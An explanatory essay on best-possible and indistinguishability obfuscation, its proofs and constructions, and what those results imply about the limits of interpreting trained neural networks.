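# Best-possible obfuscation and the limits of interpreting neural networks

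## Programs, equivalent programs and what it means to read one

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it does the same job but its code is unintelligible. Programmers have long done this by hand to protect their software. Since about 2000, cryptographers have tried to define "unintelligible" and to work out which definitions can be met. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) proposed one definition, under which the rewritten program should reveal no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job.

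Research on the interpretability of neural networks starts with programs that are already hard to read and tries to understand them. A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets in place of instructions written by a programmer. The network often works very well, but nobody can explain in detail how. Its code is about as hard to read as code scrambled on purpose. The theory of obfuscation is relevant because it deals with how much can be learned from a program's code beyond the program's behaviour, and because the answer depends on which other programs behave in the same way.

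### Function and form

Two programs can sort a list of numbers in different ways. The first finds the smallest number, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the rest of the list. The second splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front numbers. Both programs return the same output for every list, so both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. But on a list of a thousand numbers, the first makes 499,500 comparisons and the second makes fewer than 10,000.

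A program's function is which output it gives for each input, and its form is how the code computes that output. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, even if their code differs. A program that sorts every list correctly except one is therefore not equivalent to a program that sorts every list correctly.

Most of what people mean by understanding a program concerns its form. Someone who sees only a program's sorted output learns that it sorts, but can't tell which method it uses without timing it. Someone who can follow the code can find the method by reading it. If a person took a program that sorts by merging, renamed its variables at random and added a thousand steps that cancel out, the result would still be equivalent to the original.

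### Programs as networks of gates

Proofs about programs need a definition of "program" that does not depend on a programming language, and cryptographers mostly use the Boolean circuit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) defines this in the standard way as a graph without cycles, in which bits enter at the sources and each gate applies a logical operation, such as AND, OR or NOT, to the bits that reach it. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A program with loops can be turned into a circuit by fixing the input length and writing out every pass through the loop as separate gates.

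Given two bits, an AND gate outputs the smaller and an OR gate outputs the larger, so two gates can sort a pair. One circuit for sorting three bits sorts positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, which moves the largest bit to the end first. Another sorts positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 again, which moves the smallest bit to the front first. Both circuits have six gates and give the same output on all eight possible inputs.

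Eight cases are easy to check by hand, but each added input bit doubles the number of cases. Nobody has found a fast general method for deciding whether two large circuits are equivalent. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that the problem is co-NP-complete even for a simple class of logical formulas, so a fast method would prove P = NP.

A neural network fits this definition when it runs on a computer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 32 or fewer, rather than as a real number with endless digits, so every multiplication and addition is an operation on bits that gates can carry out.

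Constantinides (2019), in *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*, separates the conversion into two steps. The first rounds the numbers to finite precision, which changes the function slightly. The second replaces the rounded arithmetic with gates, producing a circuit that computes exactly what the rounded network computes. The paper works through a small network of two-input neurons with fixed weights and 4-bit arithmetic. The result is a large, irregular circuit of one- and two-input gates, with dense clusters roughly where the arithmetic operations used to be. A reader who could follow the original diagram would get little from the new one, even though both describe the same function.

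The circuit need not be astronomically larger than the network. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves this for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when their arithmetic uses a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. A transformer with d layers then becomes a circuit of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where the constant a is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers, and its number of gates grows only polynomially with n.

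Engineers have come close to building such a circuit for a whole language model. The Canadian start-up Taalas, whose first product is the subject of Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026), largely hard-wired an open model with eight billion weights into a chip. According to Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's own announcement, the chip stores the weights at 3-bit and 6-bit precision, at some cost in quality. That cost belongs to the rounding step. (A language model outputs a score for each possible next piece of text. The random choice among those pieces happens afterwards, so the function in question is the one from text to scores.)

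### Size, efficiency and access

Comparisons between equivalent programs need a limit on size, because otherwise every function can be written as a list of all its answers, which shows nothing about method. A program that sorts ten 8-bit numbers takes 80 bits of input, so its list would have 2^80 rows, roughly a million billion billion. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) observe in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that if size did not matter, such a list would be a valid obfuscation of any circuit. Two programs have comparable size if their gate counts are equal or related by a fixed polynomial. A program with s gates can then be compared with one that has, for example, s² gates, but not with one that has 2^s.

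Similarly, a procedure is "efficient" if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of its input. At size 100, a procedure that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs more than 10^30. The definition includes impractical procedures, such as one that takes n^50 steps, but proofs rely on it because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient one remains efficient. Cryptographers also disregard negligible probabilities, those that shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial, because an adversary can always guess a secret key and has a very small chance of being right.

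Someone with black-box access to a program can run it on any input they choose and see the output. Someone with white-box access has the full code, or for a neural network, the full set of weights. People who use a commercial chatbot have something close to black-box access, while people who download an open model have white-box access. White-box access includes everything black-box access offers, because anyone who has the code can run it.

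How much more someone can learn from reading a program's code than from running it depends on the function. Suppose a program contains a secret 40-bit number and reports whether a number typed in is smaller than the secret. A user can find the secret in forty queries by halving the range each time, so scrambling the code can't hide it. If the program instead reports only whether the number typed in equals the secret, a black-box user must try about half a trillion numbers on average, while anyone who can read the plain code sees the secret immediately. An obfuscator has something to protect only in the second case. For circuits, the comparison can also ignore running time. Barak and colleagues note that a circuit takes the same time on every input because all its gates operate every time.

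### Reading a neural network

White-box access to a network gives a researcher its weights and its activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce on a particular input. Most methods rely heavily on the activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies the rarer case in which the reader is a language model that gets only the weights, as text, and cannot run the network. The paper compares this to reading a program rather than watching a computation.

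Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the method a network uses. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. The most ambitious goal is a complete account, in which descriptions of every part together explain the network's behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this was long the main aim of the team at Anthropic, but that over the past year the team has moved towards work with more immediate uses in safety. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar move by the team at Google DeepMind away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both teams were deciding what to work on,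 and their decisions leave open whether a complete readable account of a large network exists.

Specialists can disagree about which algorithm a network uses, even when the network is tiny and the function it computes is known. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, a task with only 3,481 possible inputs. They reported that the networks used two methods. In the "clock" method, the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. In the "pizza" method, it averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. When they analysed a single circle in one type of network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

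Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined whole groups of neurons, including those in the published models from the earlier study. They found the same flat disc of added points in both supposed types and concluded that the networks use the same algorithm. The later analysis is broader, covering hundreds of learned mechanisms, and looks like the better guide to what networks of this kind do. The dispute also shows why calling two networks equivalent requires specifying the output. Two networks that answer all 3,481 sums correctly are equivalent if the output is the answer, but they may not be if the output is the full set of scores behind the answer.

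Researchers usually explain larger networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects or computes, such as whether a photograph contains a curve at a certain angle or whether a word is inside a quotation. Features can help someone read a network the way named variables help someone read ordinary code. If each neuron tracked exactly one feature, a researcher could label the neurons one by one and then study the connections between them. In early work, researchers looked for such a match but often failed to find it, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

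The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having each neuron take part in several. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. The features can interfere with each other, however. If a cat and a chair appear together, all three neurons fire and "bread" seems to be present too, so the scheme works only when few features are active at once. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to unpack the network into a version with one neuron for each feature, though that version might have to be much larger.

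Superposition remains a hypothesis about real networks, and Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has recently challenged it. He argues that ordinary and mostly fixable problems explain the mixed neurons in the early studies. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable to the far lower figures from earlier studies.

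### The black-box hope

For obfuscation, the most one could ask is that the code should be worth no more than black-box access. Barak and colleagues make this precise. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into an equivalent circuit O(C) that is at most polynomially larger. For every efficient procedure A that reads O(C) and outputs a single bit, there must be an efficient procedure S that can only query C and does almost as well:

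|Pr(A(O(C)) = 1) − Pr(S^C(|C|) = 1)| ≤ ε(|C|)

Here |C| is the size of the circuit, S^C means that S may run C but not look inside it, and ε is negligible. Anyone who can work out a yes-or-no fact from the scrambled code could have worked it out from the behaviour alone.

An obfuscator of this kind would have been very useful. A company could sell software built around a secret algorithm without revealing it. Anyone could publish a scrambled encryption program with a secret key inside it, so that strangers could encrypt messages but not decrypt them. Diffie and Hellman raised this idea in the paper that founded public-key cryptography.

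Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program. They constructed programs whose source code an efficient observer can rebuild from any equivalent program, however scrambled, but has almost no chance of rebuilding from black-box access alone. Code must therefore sometimes reveal more than behaviour does, and the next question is how little it can reveal.

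## What best-possible obfuscation guarantees, and the proof

No obfuscator can always keep code from revealing more than black-box access does, so Goldwasser and Rothblum instead compared an obfuscated program with other programs that compute the same function. Their obfuscator may leak facts that nobody could find by running the program, as long as an efficient reader could find the same facts in any equivalent program of the same size.

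### The definition

An obfuscator O makes random choices as it works, so two runs on the same circuit C usually give different results. O(C) stands for all the possible results together with their probabilities. Two requirements carry over from the black-box definition: O(C) must compute the same function as C, except with negligible probability, and it may be at most polynomially larger. The new requirement is that for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all equivalent circuits C1 and C2 of equal size,

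L(O(C1)) ≈ S(C2)

The learner L is a procedure that reads the obfuscated version of C1 and writes down what it finds. The simulator S gets neither C1 nor the obfuscated version. It gets C2 in plain form and has to produce the same kind of report. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two reports apart. For every efficient test D that outputs a single bit,

|Pr(D(L(O(C1))) = 1) − Pr(D(S(C2)) = 1)| ≤ ε(n)

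where n is the number of input bits and ε is negligible.

S may depend on L, but a single S has to work for every pair of circuits. The report can be anything L can write, such as a password, a guess at the programmer's method, or a whole new program, whereas the black-box definition covered only yes-or-no facts.

Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that it is enough to consider the "empty" learner, which just outputs the obfuscated program it received. If S can imitate that learner, so that O(C1) ≈ S(C2), then any other learner L can be imitated by running S on C2 and then running L on the result. The definition therefore requires only that someone who holds C2 can efficiently produce something that looks like the obfuscated C1.

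The requirement protects whatever differs between equivalent programs. Goldwasser and Rothblum give embarrassing comments in the code and signs of software bugs as examples. It also protects the choice of method. Suppose two large sorting circuits have the same size, but one starts by moving the largest bit to the end and the other starts by moving the smallest bit to the front. No efficient reader of the obfuscated code can tell which one the programmer wrote.

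### Indistinguishability obfuscation and the proof of equivalence

Barak and colleagues had already proposed a simpler definition, which does not mention learning at all. An obfuscator O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, if for all equivalent circuits C1 and C2 of equal size,

O(C1) ≈ O(C2)

A guessing game defines security. An adversary picks two equivalent circuits of the same size. Someone obfuscates one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and returns the result. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient adversary can guess which circuit was obfuscated with probability noticeably better than one half.

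Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that, for efficient obfuscators, this promise is equivalent to best-possible obfuscation. It looks weak because it doesn't specify any particular secret that the code will hide. Both directions of the proof are short.

Suppose first that O is best-possible, and let S be the simulator for the empty learner. The definition gives O(C1) ≈ S(C2). Because C2 is equivalent to itself, the definition also gives O(C2) ≈ S(C2). If a test separates O(C1) from S(C2) and O(C2) from S(C2), each with advantage at most ε, then it separates O(C1) from O(C2) with advantage at most 2ε. Since 2ε is negligible whenever ε is, O is an indistinguishability obfuscator.

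For the other direction, suppose O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and L is any efficient learner. The simulator S takes C2, runs O on it, and then runs L on the output, so S(C2) is L(O(C2)). If some efficient test D could distinguish L(O(C2)) from L(O(C1)), then running L followed by D would efficiently distinguish O(C2) from O(C1). That would contradict the assumption that O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, so O is best-possible.

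This second argument works because anyone who holds C2 can obfuscate it themselves. The result is indistinguishable from the obfuscated C1, so they learn nothing from the obfuscated C1 that they couldn't already work out.

The argument needs O to be efficient, because the simulator runs O on C2 and the definition allows only efficient simulators. Barak and colleagues described an indistinguishability obfuscator that needs no unproved assumptions but takes exponential time. It searches through all circuits in order of size and outputs the first one equivalent to its input. Equivalent inputs produce exactly the same output, so no adversary can do better than chance in the guessing game. But the output can still reveal a great deal, because someone who holds a large circuit C2 may have no feasible way to find its smallest equivalent without the obfuscator. When Goldwasser and Rothblum wrote,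 nobody knew how to build a best-possible obfuscator for general circuits, even with unlimited computing time.

### No more than any equivalent

The guarantee covers every equivalent program C2 of the right size, including the one that reveals the least. If any one of these programs hides a fact from efficient readers, the obfuscated program hides it too. This is stronger than guaranteeing only that obfuscated code reveals no more than the most transparent equivalent program, with its clear structure and sensible names.

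A password check shows how much this adds. Version A of the program stores an n-bit password p and outputs 1 if the word x that the user types matches it, so anyone who reads version A sees the password. Version B stores only y = f(p) and outputs 1 if f(x) = y, where f is a one-way permutation. Such a function scrambles n-bit words without sending any two to the same result, and it is easy to compute but infeasible to undo for a random word. The two versions are equivalent because both accept only p, but a reader of version B sees only y.

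Suppose we add idle gates to version A until it is as large as version B, then run an indistinguishability obfuscator on it. If an efficient reader could extract p from the result, it would succeed almost as often on an obfuscated version B. Otherwise, a test could tell the two obfuscated programs apart by running the reader and entering the extracted word into the program to see if it works. But anyone who has y can build and obfuscate version B, so they could use the reader to recover p from f(p), which is infeasible by assumption. The obfuscated version A therefore hides the password, even though the original contained it in readable form.

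The person who runs the obfuscator doesn't need to know f, or even that version B exists. If the guarantee covered only the most transparent equivalent, it would not protect the password, because version A reveals it.

Goldwasser and Rothblum stress that the guarantee gives no absolute assurance about what stays hidden. If every equivalent program of comparable size reveals a fact, the obfuscated one may reveal it too. This happens with the programs that Barak and colleagues used in their impossibility proof.

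### Size, padding and effort

The definition compares circuits of equal size. Adding idle gates can bring a smaller circuit up to that size, so the comparison in effect covers every equivalent circuit with no more gates than C1, but not larger ones. If version A of the password check has 500 gates and version B has 10,000, obfuscating version A directly does not guarantee that the result hides as much as version B.

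The owner can solve this by adding idle gates to C1 until it has 10,000 gates and then obfuscating it. The comparison then includes every equivalent circuit of up to 10,000 gates. With more circuits in the comparison, it is more likely that one of them hides a given fact. Goldwasser and Rothblum likewise write that a larger benchmark circuit makes the definition stronger.

Block's lecture slides on advanced cryptography, *CS 594* (2026), use padding to explain the name "best possible". Let Obf be any other obfuscator, with any security property. If we pad C to the size of Obf(C) and apply iO to both, no efficient reader can tell the results apart, because the two have the same size and compute the same function. iO(Obf(C)) can't reveal more than Obf(C), because anyone who has Obf(C) can apply iO to it. So iO applied to the padded C hides at least as much as Obf(C) does. The owner needs to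 know only how large Obf(C) would be, and the argument works even if nobody has invented Obf yet.

Padding makes the program larger and slower. The owner also has to choose a polynomial size in advance, and an equivalent program larger than that may hide more. Padding to 2^n gates would include the complete table of answers among the programs being compared, but the obfuscated program would then be at least as large as the table.

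Because of the word "efficient", the guarantee also limits only what a reader can work out in polynomial time. A reader with unlimited time could run the obfuscated program on all 2^n inputs, tabulate the function, and search through every circuit that computes it, including the shortest and the clearest. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the reader could do the same with black-box access.

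### When the best possible is easy to read

For some kinds of program, every equivalent version reveals the program's secrets. Goldwasser and Rothblum's example is the ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests input bits one at a time, always in the same order. The result of each test determines which of two arrows to follow, and every path ends in an output of 0 or 1.

A program that outputs 1 for the input 101 and 0 for the other seven 3-bit inputs is what cryptographers call a point function. The password check is another example. A wasteful diagram for the program tests all three bits along every path, which takes seven tests. But if the first bit is 0 or the second bit is 1, the output must be 0, so any later tests on those paths are unnecessary. Removing them leaves three tests, and the only path to the output 1 requires the first bit to be 1, the second to be 0, and the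 third to be 1, which spells out 101.

Bryant proved in 1986 that, for a given order of tests, every function has a unique smallest diagram, and that an efficient procedure can find it from any other diagram for the function. That procedure is therefore a best-possible obfuscator for diagrams. All equivalent diagrams reduce to the same one, so even a reader with unlimited time can't tell from the published diagram which one the programmer drew.

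Yet anybody can read the secret point off the published diagram by following the path to 1. With a 100-bit secret, the smallest diagram has 100 tests, while a black-box user would need about 2^99 guesses on average. Every decision diagram for the function reveals the secret once someone reduces it, so the obfuscator hasn't failed. The secret is exposed because the output must be a diagram. The same function can be written as a general circuit in the form of version B of the password check, which hides the secret if one-way permutations exist. How much the best possible obfuscation hides therefore depends on which programs count as alternatives.

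General circuits would be in a similar position if P were equal to NP, meaning that whenever solutions to a problem could be checked efficiently, they could also be found efficiently. An efficient procedure could then find the smallest circuit equivalent to any given one, taking the first in alphabetical order if there were several. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that this procedure would be a perfect best-possible obfuscator, even though it would remove all redundancy and disguise from the program. A best-possible obfuscation therefore need not be unreadable, though a compact circuit may still be hard for a person to follow.

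The existence of an obfuscator does not by itself prove that anything can stay secret. But *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, 2014) proves that one-way functions exist if efficient iO exists and efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems (even if they only have to succeed for infinitely many input lengths). One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

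### Why unlimited readers can learn more

The obfuscator for decision diagrams is secure even against readers with unlimited time. Goldwasser and Rothblum asked whether general programs could have nearly as much protection, which they call statistical security. It means that no test, however slow, can distinguish the learner's report from the simulator's with more than a small constant advantage. They found this almost certainly impossible, even for a very simple class of programs.

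The class is 3-CNF formulas. Such a formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three input bits to have a stated value. A formula is satisfiable if some input meets every condition. Showing such an input proves that the formula is satisfiable, and the proof is quick to check. Nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe there is none.

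A perfect best-possible obfuscator for these formulas would supply one. Let φ be a formula, and let ψ be a plainly unsatisfiable formula of the same size. Let S be the simulator for the empty learner. S is efficient and randomized, so its output depends on its input formula and a string of random bits.

If φ is unsatisfiable, then φ and ψ are equivalent, because both output 0 on every input. With perfect security, S(φ) and S(ψ) then have the same set of possible outputs, so there are random strings r and r′ for which S gives the same output on φ with r as on ψ with r′. If φ is satisfiable, there are no such strings, because S(φ) always computes the same function as φ, which outputs 1 on some input, while S(ψ) outputs 0 on every input. The pair (r, r′) is therefore a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable, and anyone can check it by running S twice.

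The full theorem allows some error. Suppose the simulator's output and the obfuscator's output differ by a statistical distance of at most 1/10, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The simulator's outputs for two equivalent formulas are then within 1/5 of each other, while those for two inequivalent formulas are at least about 4/5 apart. Known protocols can verify which case holds, and that ability would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes built on top of NP, and few complexity theorists expect it to collapse.

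The theorem applies even to best-possible obfuscators that take unlimited time. For iO, it rules out only efficient obfuscators, because a slow search for the smallest circuit achieves perfect iO. If the hierarchy does not collapse, any efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for 3-CNF formulas leaves a statistical trace of the original in its output for at least some formulas. Its security depends on that trace being infeasible to find.

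Komargodski and colleagues reused this construction to get their one-way functions. In the simplest case, the function takes the obfuscator's random bits as input and outputs the resulting obfuscation of a circuit that always returns 0. Suppose someone could reverse this function. To test whether a formula is satisfiable, they would obfuscate it and then look for random bits that turn the zero circuit into the same result. If the formula is unsatisfiable, its obfuscation looks like an obfuscated zero circuit, so the search often succeeds. If it is satisfiable, no such bits exist. (This needs an obfuscator that never changes a program's function. For obfuscators that occasionally do, the paper obfuscates the circuit twice.)

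### Building an obfuscator

In 2007 nobody knew how to build a best-possible obfuscator for general programs, and Goldwasser and Rothblum had some reason to doubt that a construction was close. They proved that best-possible obfuscation fails in an idealised setting where programs can call a shared random function and a reader can watch the calls. They argued that an obfuscator for ordinary programs would need to hide a circuit's internal computations, which looked like a large step. According to Komargodski and colleagues, Garg and others proposed the first candidate for general programs in 2013. It relied on new mathematical tools whose security was uncertain.

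Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for other reasons. There are four of them:

- Learning with errors: it is hard to find a secret list of numbers from many linear equations about it when every equation is slightly off.
- Learning parity with noise, in a version that uses large numbers: the same task is hard when most of the equations are exact but a small random fraction are nonsense.
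- Local pseudorandom generators: some function stretches a short random seed into a noticeably longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- A Diffie–Hellman assumption: in certain pairs of groups built from elliptic curves, it is hard to recognise the result of combining two hidden exponents.

The proof needs each problem to be subexponentially hard, meaning that no attacker who runs for 2^(k^c) steps can succeed against a problem of size k, where c is a constant above zero that may be small. One reason is that two circuits count as equivalent only if they agree on all 2^n possible n-bit inputs. The security proof in effect switches from one circuit to the other one input at a time, and the attacker's possible gains add up over the 2^n switches. Each switch must therefore be secure against attackers who can do more than 2^n work,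 so k has to be at least about n^(1/c). For a program with 100 input bits, k has to be at least about 10,000 if c is 1/2 and 100 million if c is 1/4.

Such numbers are part of why iO remains a theoretical tool. The obfuscated program is only polynomially larger than the original, but the polynomials are enormous. Block's slides from April 2026 list the lack of practical constructions as a main drawback. PSE, a research group in the Ethereum community, announced "the first signs of practical iO" in May 2025. In the 2026 roadmap for its *Machina iO* project, which PSE puts at 20% complete, obfuscation at 64 bits or more is still a goal. Obfuscating a network with billions of weights is far beyond current constructions.

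*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length. Security is required only for pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a certain weak system of logic. Earlier constructions of this type needed subexponentially hard iO for circuits, but this one works with polynomially hard iO.

A larger group of researchers is looking for an obfuscator that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that Jain, Lin and Sahai's would not, since a large quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problem it relies on. The alternatives mostly use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie learning with errors. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom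 Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions and that researchers have broken many of these. Hsieh, Jain and Lin report structural weaknesses in earlier proposals in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, and offer a new assumption in their place.

Branco and colleagues try to simplify the problem instead. As their title indicates, they find that if learning with errors is hard, it would be enough to obfuscate pseudorandom functions, which use a short secret key to produce outputs that look random. Researchers could then concentrate on this one narrow and well-understood class of functions.

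### The new algorithms of 2026

Every construction of this kind relies on certain problems being hard to solve, and AI systems have recently found faster algorithms for several famous ones. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a review group of more than twenty cryptographers, who wrote that the attack falls far short of breaking current standards and that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction uses the unstructured form of learning with errors and was never meant to resist quantum computers, so the attack gives no new reason to doubt its security. Candidates that build on structured lattices, such as Cini and colleagues', which uses NTRU, are more at risk from further progress on such attacks.

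The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier might seem more serious. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, the problem of solving 3-CNF formulas, takes at least 2^(δn) steps for n variables and some constant δ > 0. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II* that OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly exp(n/√(log n)) steps. That is 2^(o(n)), meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

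Specialists have been calm about the practical consequences. Ryan Williams of MIT called it "still a theoretical result" in an AFP interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. The cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai urged her colleagues to "think very hard about the assumptions we are using" in Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, but she was responding to the lattice results. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break the schemes people use. None of these remarks is about iO.

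For a million variables, √(log n) is about 3.7, so, leaving constants aside, the new algorithm cuts the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 270,000. An assumption of 2^(n^c) hardness with c = 1/2 fails only if an attack brings the exponent down to about 1,000. For any c below 1, n/√(log n) exceeds n^c once n is large enough, so a 2^o(n) algorithm of this kind does not by itself contradict subexponential hardness.

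Of the four assumptions, the one about local generators is closest to 3-SAT. Recovering the seed from the output means satisfying many conditions that each involve a few seed bits, so the new algorithm yields a 2^o(n) attack on an n-bit seed. The construction can still be secure, because it needs only 2^(n^c) hardness for some small c. Translating the other three problems into 3-SAT takes more variables than the secret has bits, which can cancel the algorithm's speedup.

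A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P = NP, and all four assumptions would fail. Best-possible obfuscation would still exist, but an obfuscator could just publish the smallest equivalent circuit.

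## What the guarantee says about a trained network

The best-possible obfuscation guarantee covers programs that an obfuscator has produced, so it applies directly to a trained neural network only if someone has obfuscated that network. Nobody has obfuscated the networks that interpretability researchers study. Even for an obfuscated network, the consequences of the guarantee depend on which other programs compute the same function.

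### A network with a readable equivalent

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) studies a network with a known readable equivalent. The network plays a miniature version of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the network's 20,486 weights in a single reply, leaving about 96% of them at zero, and the network was never trained.

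The researchers gave the weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 test game states. The two models also described the same method, in which the network ignores the bricks. Two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the paddle moves toward that column.

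Let N be the network and T be one of the Python programs. Both can be written as circuits, and we can pad the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing until it matches the size of the larger. We assume for now that N and T give the same output on every possible board, including boards nobody tested.

Now suppose N's owner obfuscates it and publishes only O(N). T is still equivalent to O(N), but that doesn't make O(N) readable. O(N) reveals no more than T does, and no more than any other equivalent network of that size, including ones far more tangled than N.

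Suppose an efficient procedure R could recover T from O(N), and let U be any tangled network that is the same size as N and plays identically. As with the password check, R would have to work almost as often on O(U) as on O(N), so anyone with U could obfuscate it and run R to get T. O(N) is therefore readable only if some efficient procedure turns every equivalent network of that size into a readable one.

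Such a procedure probably exists for Breakout. Someone could run the obfuscated network on a few thousand boards, notice that the paddle always moves toward the landing column, and write T from scratch. A rule this simple can be inferred from the network's behaviour, so obfuscation can't hide it.

A network that computes the password check, by contrast, can be readable. For the password 101, one ReLU neuron is enough. It multiplies the three input bits by 1, −1 and 1, adds the results and subtracts 1. The input 101 gives 1, while the other seven inputs give zero or a negative number, which ReLU turns into 0. For a longer password, the neuron uses a weight of 1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0, and subtracts one less than the number of 1s. Anyone who sees the weights can read the password from their signs, so the readable equivalent of this N is N itself.

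But if the owner pads N to the size of the version that stores only f(p) and then obfuscates it, recovering the password is as hard as reversing f. No efficient reader can then find a readable program of the same size, even though one exists.

### If no readable equivalent exists

Obfuscation limits what a reader with realistic computing power can extract from one piece of code. A separate limit is that no exact rewriting of N can be easier to read than the clearest program that computes the same function. This holds for every method of interpretation, even for readers with unlimited time. If T exists, this second limit matters little, and the only difficulty is finding T.

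Suppose instead that no program of comparable size is both equivalent to N and readable. Then N was unreadable before anyone obfuscated it. Faster computers would not help, because even a search through every circuit of that size would find no readable equivalent of N. Researchers would have to accept a much longer program or an approximate one, or ask narrower questions about N. Even a narrow question can be hard to answer. For example, Aaronson points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard.

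Handwritten digits may be closer to this situation than Breakout is. Goworek and colleagues trained a network with the same two hidden layers of 32 neurons to recognise digits, and it classified 96.7% of test images correctly. They also asked Astra to write the weights for such a network without training or access to the images, and the resulting networks averaged 49.6%. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit, a method anyone can follow, got 82.0%. These results don't prove that the trained network has no readable equivalent, but they show that knowing roughly what digits look like is not enough to write one.

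*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* raises the similar question of whether any other kind of model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be easier to read. That comparison includes all equally good models, not only exact equivalents, so it is more likely to include a readable one.

The theorem can't settle which situation a given network is in. An obfuscator would work on N whether or not T exists.

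### Training compared with obfuscation

An obfuscator takes a program and returns an equivalent one. Training starts with examples, an architecture and random weights, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, so it has no original program to disguise. Nor has anyone shown that two training runs that learn the same function produce weights that no efficient test can tell apart. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a trained network hides anything.

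The guarantee implies that a trained network N, in plain form, reveals at least as much as its obfuscated version O(N) would. How much more a reader can learn from N depends on the form that training gave it.

In small networks, the extra information can be considerable. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole, and gave Astra only the weights. For the Whac-A-Mole network, Astra found the nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network, trained far less, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

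The researchers trace this to training, which doesn't adjust the weights on an input that is never active. Those weights keep their small starting values, so the first layer is close to a map of where objects appeared. A simple heatmap shows a person the same thing. But Astra missed how the game works. It mistook the "do nothing" action, which whacks the mole, for something the player avoids, so it was still far from having T even though it knew the game's layout.

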